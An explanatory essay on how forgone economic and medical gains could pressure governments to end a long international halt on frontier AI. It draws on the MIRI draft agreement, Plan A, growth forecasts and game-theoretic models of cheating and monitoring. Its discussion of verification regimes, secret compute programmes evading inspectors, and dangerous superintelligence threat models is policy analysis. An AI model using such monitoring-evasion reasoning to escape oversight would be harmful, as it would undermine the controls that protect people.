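# How Forgone Economic Gains Could Build Pressure to End a Long Halt on Frontier AI

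## What a decades-long halt would stop and what it would allow

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers want governments to stop companies from building more capable ones, because they expect progress to lead to artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and doubt that anyone could control it. Such a halt would be binding and internationally agreed, and the strictest proposals would keep it in place for decades.

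A decades-long halt would have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. More capable AI might have raised incomes, sped up medical research or made a country's industry more competitive, and governments that kept the halt would give up those gains. They would also have to keep defending that choice through successive elections or changes of leader. No such halt exists to observe, so the only evidence comes from economic models, today's AI politics and what happened to restrictions on other things.

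How much a halt gives up depends on which activity it stops. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through computer chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and large runs take more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion). If governments ban training but allow inference, people keep the AI they already have and lose only the AI that would have come next.

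### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published design for a halt. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its governing council, and recruit or pressure every other state that could build frontier AI.

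Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low even by the standards of 2025: Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so no company could legally repeat either run. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revise it. To enforce the limit, inspectors would track the specialised chips that large runs require. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

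Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little more than four years, and a developer would not need permission to use that amount. This is why the draft includes its most contentious part, a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

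Companies could still run existing models in monitored data centres, and the draft explicitly exempts narrow AI, meaning AI built for a specific use such as driving a car. A columnist at Semafor argued in July 2026 that, given enough data centres, current systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier work stopped. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the economy could keep growing under a halt, only more slowly than it might have.

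The permission to keep using existing models may not survive a late halt, though. Scher and colleagues focused their rules on training because they assumed that governments would act before anyone had trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, or one that can automate much of AI research. If such a model already exists, they write, governments would need to control inference too. A late halt could therefore leave people with better tools than an early one would, or it could take away tools they already use, which is a much more visible loss.

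The draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test open, but suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solved problems that stretches over years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
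- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

None of these conditions refers to the benefits that people are giving up. A government could come to find that loss unbearable while every condition remained unmet, and it would then need a way to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave when the goal is still unmet. Finke thinks an AI agreement also needs such an exit, and suggests four months' notice, partly because governments are likely to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster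 than they do in other fields. If that is right, a halt is more likely to end because one large member withdraws than because everyone agrees that its goal has been met.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that some of the agreement's machinery could serve authoritarian ends. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance far lower will weigh the drawbacks quite differently.

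### Why some proposals need decades

The case for a halt lasting decades rests mostly on uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably hard and that a mistake with superintelligence could be impossible to undo. They allow that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still choose a shorter one. Misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power would need years of attention even if alignment turned out to be easy.

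Having AI do the alignment research could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues don't trust this plan because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be unsafe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

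The longest timetables come from people who want smarter humans to work out how to make AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Their side of the debate sees enhancing human intelligence as part of the answer. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant said Yudkowsky ranks enhancing adults as the top priority once AI development has paused. Another participant, who had co-written an earlier proposal for editing adults' genes, now considers that much harder than editing embryos, which he thinks is quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

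Enhancing embryos involves a delay that money can't shorten, because the children have to be born, grow up and train before they can do any research, which takes perhaps 25 years. If the technique takes another ten or twenty years to develop, the halt has to last 35 to 45 years before the first enhanced researchers start work. Raising the intelligence of a whole population would take longer. A member of the *AI 2040* team put the minimum for that at roughly 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. He also questioned the premise, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. These are informed guesses from a forum thread, and nobody has shown that the method would work.

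### Plan A, a shorter design

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, contains a rival proposal called Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario, the whole world then pauses new training runs while the two countries negotiate and learn to inspect each other's computing facilities.

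Training resumes in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. Around 2035, they pause capability increases at the level of top human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then do alignment research and other work, and the governments allow the move to superintelligence in 2040. Under the scenario's assumptions, an unrestrained race would have reached superintelligence in 2030. Kokotajlo adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

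Plan A's supporters have reasons for not waiting longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, lists the ways in which delay becomes dangerous:

- Deals decay. The START and New START arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years.
- The scenario's authors assume that China might hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and they calculate that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.
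- Chips and algorithms improve until modest hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.
- Other threats that AI might have helped with, such as engineered pandemics, keep accumulating.

Only the last of these is a forgone gain. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gives a more economic explanation. He says the planners rejected a full shutdown, which they call Plan S, because the agreement would be unstable over time, so governments have to keep moving forward and also give people a dividend of sorts. The planners think that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Soares gives a full shutdown better odds than Plan A. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks humans who work on alignment with AI help are likely to settle on wrong answers.

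Who is right about stability matters because the two designs give up very different amounts. Under Plan A, people would have expert-level AI throughout the late 2030s and would forgo only what superintelligence might have added between 2030 and 2040. Under the MIRI draft, they would forgo nearly everything beyond the general models that existed when the halt began, for as long as it lasted. Any political pressure created by forgone gains would therefore be far greater under the MIRI draft.

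As of October 2026 no government has agreed to either. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the obstacles in July as a gridlocked Congress, a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China. In June China's top diplomat had said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, which falls far short of a ban on training. Plan A's own team estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like the plan will happen.

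### Three kinds of cost

People who argue about the price of a halt often mean different things by it, and the differences decide who would object and when.

The one-off loss comes when the halt begins. Share prices already include the growth that investors expect from better AI, so they would fall on the announcement. Firms would also be left with debts and equipment taken on for training runs they could no longer do. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one participant guessed that the crash at the start of Plan A would be 30 to 50% as large as the crash from physically dismantling the chip supply chain, and saw this first shock, with the industry outcry around it, as a main political barrier to starting at all. Another replied that part of this reasoning was too pessimistic, because investors would also see a good chance of an early restart. Neither had a model to support the numbers.

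Each year of the halt also brings forgone gains, the difference between what people earn, cure and produce under it and what they would have earned, cured and produced without it. These gains overlap with the one-off loss because share prices reflect expected future profits. Much of the first-day fall is investors' estimate of the profits forgone in all later years, so adding the two losses together counts those profits twice.

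A country's gain from ending the halt now is the future benefit it expects from doing so. Lifting a halt after 20 years does not recover the income lost in that time, so a government that follows the textbook rule on sunk costs would ignore that loss, however much its voters resent it.

A little arithmetic shows why this last quantity can mislead. Suppose that lifting the halt would be worth G to a country whenever it did so, and that the country discounts the future at a rate r per year. Lifting the halt a year from now is then worth G/(1 + r) today, so one more year of waiting costs the difference:

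G − G/(1 + r) = rG/(1 + r)

If G is 100 (an invented figure) and r is 3%, ending the halt now is worth 100, while waiting another year costs a little under 3. An opponent of the halt can correctly quote the first number, and a defender the second.

G may change during a halt. Unused chips and methods may pile up, which researchers call an overhang, and this makes the jump after the halt is lifted larger and more dangerous. G also leaves out the risk that led governments to stop, and a government has to set that risk against G. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a rival of cheating may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government might then end the halt even if its citizens had never missed the income.

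## How forgone income adds up over the years

A small difference in growth does little harm in one year and a great deal over thirty, because each year's growth builds on the last. Suppose an economy grows at a rate g under a halt and would grow at g + d without one. After T years, output without the halt is larger than output under it by a factor of

((1 + g + d) / (1 + g))^T

The size of the gap depends almost entirely on T and on d, the extra annual growth that the halt prevents, and hardly at all on the growth rate g.

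In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said AI could raise global growth by up to half a percentage point a year, according to The Straits Times' *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*. She likened a decade of growth at 3.5% instead of 3% to adding an economy the size of ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries. Under the formula, the faster-growing economy would be about 5% larger after ten years. If the extra half point lasted thirty years, which Georgieva did not claim, the gap would reach 16%.

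Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to between 10 and 15%. The Oxford economist Ian Goldin calls this a delusion in *From AI boom to economic bust*, published in The Korea Times. If Amodei is right, and growth would stay at 2% under a halt, output without the halt would be at least 2.1 times as large after ten years and at least 9.6 times as large after thirty.

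These figures compare output in a single year. The accumulated loss is the sum of every year's shortfall, and it grows faster. If output grows at 3% a year instead of 3.5%, the shortfalls over the first ten years add up to about a third of one year's output at the starting level. Over thirty years they add up to about 4.4 years of output at that level, so a halt three times as long makes the accumulated loss some 13 times larger.

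### Why the growth forecasts disagree

Recent forecasts of AI's contribution to growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than ten points. The low ones come from economists who estimate how many of the economy's tasks AI can help with, how much more productive it makes that work, and how many firms will adopt it, and multiply the three.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) surveys these studies. For the United States, estimates of the share of tasks that AI will make more productive range from 5 to 15%. Customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15% more productive with an AI assistant, while some estimates for other office tasks reach 50% or more. If AI makes 5% of tasks 15% more productive, output rises by 0.75% in total, or about 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. If it makes 15% of tasks 50% more productive, output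 rises by 7.5%, or about 0.7 points a year, which is ten times as much.

Published estimates are spread out in much the same way. The World Bank puts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate at 0.07 points a year and Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani's at about one point. Briggs and Kodnani assume that AI keeps improving and that firms adopt it widely. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, gave a range of 0.1 to 0.4 points in April 2026, Lokmat Times reported. According to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence and Europe’s growth potential*, the IMF expects Europe's productivity to rise by about 1.1% over five years, which works out at roughly 0.2 points a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 0.4 to 1.2 points for its members, according to Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*. The upper estimates also vary. The IMF's *Shaping Asia’s Future* (2026)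 allowed for up to 0.8 points in March, compared with the half point that Georgieva gave seven months later.

Economists also disagree about how long the boost would last, which matters more over a halt of several decades than its size in any one year. Most of the American studies in the World Bank's survey assume a one-time improvement that takes about a decade to arrive. On that assumption, the gap in the IMF case would reach 5% after ten years and stay there instead of growing to 16%. Earlier technologies give some reason for caution about longer booms. The World Bank cites estimates that electrification added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe and that information technology added about 0.5. Over the 12 years it assumes for each, those boosts would leave an economy about 11% and 6% larger, respectively.

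Forecasts of 10% growth or more rely on a different mechanism, which the foundation Open Philanthropy describes in its study of growth above 30% a year. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas, so growth accelerated. The link broke in the late 19th century because richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer brought extra workers. AI that could do most human work would restore the link, because an economy can use its output to build more computers.

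The boldest forecasters expect this to happen soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Amodei has raised his upper figure. His January 2026 essay floated sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year once AI meaningfully speeds up science, according to the commentator saanyaojha in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

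The main objection is that the work AI can't do would limit growth. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on things like care and construction, where productivity grows slowly, and those sectors slow growth across the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. In a crude case where people always want goods and services in the same proportions, and machines take over 20% of all work at no cost, the freed workers can move to the remaining 80%, so output rises by at most a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). To make output 2.1 times as large in this way, machines would have to take over more than half of all work. Amodei's forecast therefore requires AI that replaces people across most of the economy, not just a better office assistant.

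Goldin's sceptical argument allows for more growth than he suggests. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so he calculates that doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. If that happened within ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, more than three times the IMF's upper figure. He doesn't claim this will happen, and he expects AI to slow growth in other ways, for instance by raising energy prices.

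Anthropic's economists have published three scenarios for the United States in 2030. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, output in the modest scenario is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 32.4% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them very fast. Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not predictions. It sells AI, so it has an interest in high expectations.

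So far, the national accounts give little support to the high forecasts. Gourinchas said in April that the IMF could not yet see productivity gains from AI across whole economies. Era Dabla-Norris, also of the IMF, told Reuters in October that the aggregate evidence was still much weaker than the scale of investment might suggest. Spending on data centres already adds to growth, but that is separate from making workers more productive.

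The table extends several of these forecasts to thirty years. Growth under the halt is 3% in every row except Amodei's, where it is 2%. Only the arithmetic is certain, because none of the forecasters claimed the boost would last that long.

| Extra growth without a halt | Larger output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2% |
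| 0.5 points (IMF, upper figure) | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 1 point (World Bank, optimistic scenario) | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 1.9 points (World Bank, transformative scenario) | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| 8 points (Amodei, low end) | 113% | 353% | 863% |

### What existing AI would deliver anyway

The rows in the table overstate the forgone gains, because they count everything AI might add to growth. Under a halt that still allowed inference, firms could keep adopting the models that already exist. Only the difference between the two boosts is a loss:

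d = (growth from AI without a halt) − (growth from existing AI under the halt)

The World Bank does not estimate the second quantity, but there are signs that it is not small. It reports that fewer than one in five American firms use AI. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, says there is a large gap between the work AI could help with and the work people use it for. Much of the growth that the cautious forecasters expect could come from closing that gap, which a ban on training would not prevent.

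If existing AI delivered 0.3 of the IMF's 0.5 points (an invented split), the economy would grow at 3.3% under the halt and 3.5% without one. The gap would be about 2% after ten years and 6% after thirty, well under half the earlier figures. Subtracting existing AI's contribution barely changes Amodei's case. Even if existing AI raised American growth under the halt from 2% to 2.5%, output without the halt would still be 2.0 times as large as with it after ten years and 8.3 times after thirty.

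Subtracting the gains from existing AI therefore widens the disagreement between the two camps. Someone who thinks AI is a useful tool like the internet should expect a halt to cost rather little, since most of that tool already exists. Someone who expects AI to replace most human work should expect a halt to cost nearly all of that future's gains. In Anthropic's scenarios, for example, if existing AI could deliver the modest scenario by itself, a halt would give up about 6% of American output in 2030 relative to the substantial scenario and about 23% relative to the extreme one.

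A halt would become harder to defend as the years passed. Existing AI probably gives growth a one-time boost, which ends when most firms that can use it have adopted it. In the early years of a halt, growth would look healthy and the loss would be small. Later the boost would fade, and if frontier AI would have kept adding to growth, d would rise towards its full value. A halt that also restricted inference would remove even the early boost.

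### Past losses and the gain from ending the halt now

In the IMF case, annual income after twenty years of the halt is about 9% lower than it would have been without it, and the accumulated shortfall is about 1.6 years of output at the starting level. Ending the halt would not recover that lost income, so a forward-looking government would weigh only the gain from ending it now.

The gain from lifting the halt, as a share of national income, can stay the same however long the halt has lasted. Suppose governments had frozen AI research and hardware as well as training, so that after twenty years developers start again exactly where they stopped. Growth rises from 3% to 3.5%, and ten years later the country is 5% richer than if the halt had continued. Lifting the halt after two years would have brought the same 5% gain over the next decade, even though the accumulated shortfall is about a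 hundred times larger after twenty years than after two.

A campaigner can quote the 9%, and a voter who hears it may reasonably think that ending the halt would recover it. That would happen only if the economy could catch up with the path it would have followed without the halt. If the country in the example caught up within five years of lifting the halt, its income after those five years would be about 13% higher than under a continued halt. If it only grew half a percentage point a year faster, its income would be about 2.5% higher.

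### When chips and methods keep improving

An overhang of chips and methods would make catching up possible, because developers could move faster after the halt than they could have before it. The economist Li Gan (2026) has built the most explicit model of this so far in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan dates the paper November 2026 and takes many of its inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario work.

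The model covers the progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes developers 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that the stock of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) doubles every six months and keeps doubling during a pause, when capability stays fixed. Quadrupling the compute devoted to research only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

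Gan's formulas then give the time a developer needs to cross the same stretch after a pause, with half of its compute on research as before:

| Length of pause | Time needed after restart | Total time from the start of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 months |

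A one-year pause delays the final result by only about five months, because the extra chips make up for the rest of the delay. This overhang increases the gain from lifting the halt each year, since the benefits would arrive sooner once it ended. It also reduces the loss from waiting another year. If G, the gain from ending the halt now, grows by a fraction h each year, waiting a year loses (r − h)G/(1 + r) instead of rG/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate as before. With G at 100, r at 3% and h at 2%, the loss falls from almost 3 to a little under 1.

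The overhang offsets less of each added year as the pause lengthens. In the table, the second year of pausing adds about seven months to the total and the third adds nine. An overhang can't save more than the 18 months the stretch would have taken at the start, so beyond a few years, almost all of each extra year is lost. The gain from ending the halt rises quickly at first and then levels off, unless the overhang also speeds up progress after this stretch.

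Income would also rise more slowly than AI capability. The World Bank notes that electrification took decades to produce economic gains because factories had to be redesigned around it. A country that lifted its halt might have far better AI within a year and still need ten or twenty years to reorganise hospitals, offices and supply chains. Five years is therefore close to the fastest it could recover all the lost income.

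A developer could also spend the extra compute on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, shows that a company that starts a year late can repeat the original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because it has four times as much in total. It reaches each milestone one year late and can put the rest of its compute into safety research. Under one such policy, in which the company first puts all its compute into safety research, customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years and all of it over the first two. In that model the loss comes early and a later recovery makes up for part of it, which is the reverse of what happens in a decades-long halt.

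Whether an overhang builds up depends on what governments freeze. If neither compute nor methods improve, a developer needs 18 months after the restart, however long the pause lasted. The MIRI draft would ban research into better general-purpose methods but let companies run existing models, so data centres could keep growing to serve customers. The overhang would then be mostly chips. If researchers broke the ban, or it covered too little, better methods would accumulate too. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, ten years of unhindered progress would cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 59,000.

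The weakest part of Gan's model for a long halt is its assumption that the stock of chips grows at a fixed rate whatever governments do. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, and a halt would remove that motive. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment. The growth also can't continue at that rate for decades. If compute doubled every six months for ten years, it would grow about a millionfold, and Gan's formula would then shrink the 18-month stretch to roughly a day. The model describes a three-year pause and is little help in estimating the size of an overhang after thirty years.

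### Income and the stability of an agreement

Gan uses the shrinking catch-up times to ask whether a pause agreement could hold between two rival countries, one of which leads by six months. If the leader stopped alone, its rival would need 12 months to catch up, because much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but the rival keeps adding chips, so a secret programme could close it faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

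Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a cheat. Gan works out how much monitoring an agreement needs by giving each country a payoff for every outcome: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that races secretly while the other waits. To deter cheating, the expected number of discoveries per month, m, must be at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

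where w is the number of months the other country has to respond. Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and no country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and in Gan's example w falls below that in month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until about month 32. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

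In this model, a government that detects cheating follows the sunk-cost rule by ignoring what it has already spent on monitoring. It compares the payoff from restarting its own programme, 1.0, with the payoff from continuing to wait, 0.6. Restarting is the better choice, and the rival knows this, which helps deter it from cheating.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the two basic values behind them. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish the stretch first.

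The payoffs also leave out the forgone gains. Pausing costs a country 0.2 and developing AI costs it 0.8, so a pause saves money and no lost income builds up. Gan's agreement fails purely because cheating becomes easier. Raising the cost of pausing in the same formulas shows the effect of lost income. If pausing costs 0.3, both countries gain less from the agreement and are more tempted to cheat. The response time they need rises from 6.9 to 8.7 months, and the agreement fails in about month 12 instead of month 19. If pausing costs 0.5, which is still less than the cost of developing AI, they need 13.6 months to respond from the start but have only 12, so they would never sign.

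The risk that motivated the halt is a reason to keep it in place, but that risk may shrink over time. In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research while they pause. If both comply, the chance of a catastrophe once development resumes falls from 80% with no pause to 27% after a one-year pause and 7% after two years. These figures come from a scenario in which racing is extremely dangerous, and they assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79% after a two-year pause. If safety research works as well as in the favourable case, ending the halt becomes more attractive every year, even with no overhang. A government could then have good reason to wait at first but resume development later, even if its forecast of AI's effect on income stayed the same.

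## Delayed medical advances and the patients who would campaign

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If more capable AI could prevent many of those deaths, each year of a halt would mean lost lives as well as lost income. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument in the most detail, although in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction.

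In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation but may also gain many healthy years, while refusing it means facing a small risk of death every day, which adds up. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will die anyway. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations to later work.

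### The 97% threshold and the cost of waiting

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That works out at 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

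(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. The comparison with never launching is also a little unfair to supporters of a halt, because the halt in the MIRI draft would end once superintelligence was safe enough to build. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually.

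The rest of his paper is therefore about how long to wait. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 points. The person also has a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that had an even chance of success, which is a loss of a little over 1 point, so waiting is better. When the risk has fallen to 20%, the gain and loss from another year are both about 2 points, and there is little reason to wait any longer.

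Let a be the yearly death rate before the launch, b the rate after it, and s the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 for a tenth a year). Bostrom's assumptions then imply launching once the risk has fallen to

(a − b) / (a + s)

which is about 19% in this example. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, it takes eight months.

The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow. If the research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years from a starting risk of 80% and 35 years from 99%. It also grows if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years from a starting risk of 50% and 76 years from 80%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, those figures fall to zero and 27 years.

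Bostrom's own model can justify a halt lasting decades for someone who puts the risk at 80% or more and expects safety research to make little headway. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly those views. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about the level of risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody knows either number. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger.

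Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in safety work, so he expects safety to improve quickly for a year or so and then more slowly. In several of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a little over a year, even if the starting risk is 50%. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A halt like the one MIRI proposes would stop developers before the stage where Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest. Scher and colleagues would answer that a system capable enough to help may already be too dangerous to study.

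### Why the old and the sick should want it sooner

The best launch date differs from person to person, since someone who expects to die soon loses more by waiting. The same formula gives a rough idea of the difference, if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year:

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | none |
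| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

A 20-year-old and a cancer patient could agree on every fact about AI and still prefer launch dates more than a decade apart. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people should also prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice recommend, the best launch date for society is also earlier.

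Many very old people still place a high value on living longer. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much the patients valued the time.

But the people who decide when to lift a halt are rarely very old or very ill, so the sick would have to press their case from outside that group. Bostrom points out that the decision-makers would do best for themselves by waiting for decades, and that by then successors with the same reason to wait may have replaced them. He worries that a halt could therefore go on indefinitely.

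### What the calculation leaves out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining one strand of ethics, which he would not endorse on its own. He had already considered family ties and thinks they roughly cancel out, since some grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and some adults would hurry for the sake of their parents.

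That answers the objection only for living relatives. People who want humanity to survive have another reason to wait, and Bostrom accepts that this belongs to an analysis he has not done. Another commenter argued that his reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts to the next generation. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

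A participant in the same discussion cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in plain terms, but more of them did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. How voters respond to a halt may therefore depend on which side gets them to think about the future.

According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Bostrom's earlier work estimated that the future could hold far more than 10^23 human lives. If those lives count as much as present ones, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs saving billions of people now. Few patients would accept that as a reason to go without treatment.

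The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he expects the average person to find the gamble absurd. He also calls Bostrom's restriction of the analysis to existing people a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will use. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In the forum discussion he compared it to advice for a surgical patient, who still makes the final decision, but launching superintelligence would also put billions of other people at risk.

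### Why medicine is a stronger argument than income

Bostrom mostly counts years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares extra life with extra income and finds that they justify very different amounts of risk. He starts from the amount that Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption.

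As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing. Economists measure how fast this happens with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows. Jones first imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. He invented the risk figures for illustration.

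In Jones's second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, and AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. Jones gives the first three rows, and the last follows from his formula.

| What AI delivers | Highest risk, γ = 2 | Highest risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
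| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Half the death rate, growth still 2% | 25.8% | 25.4% |

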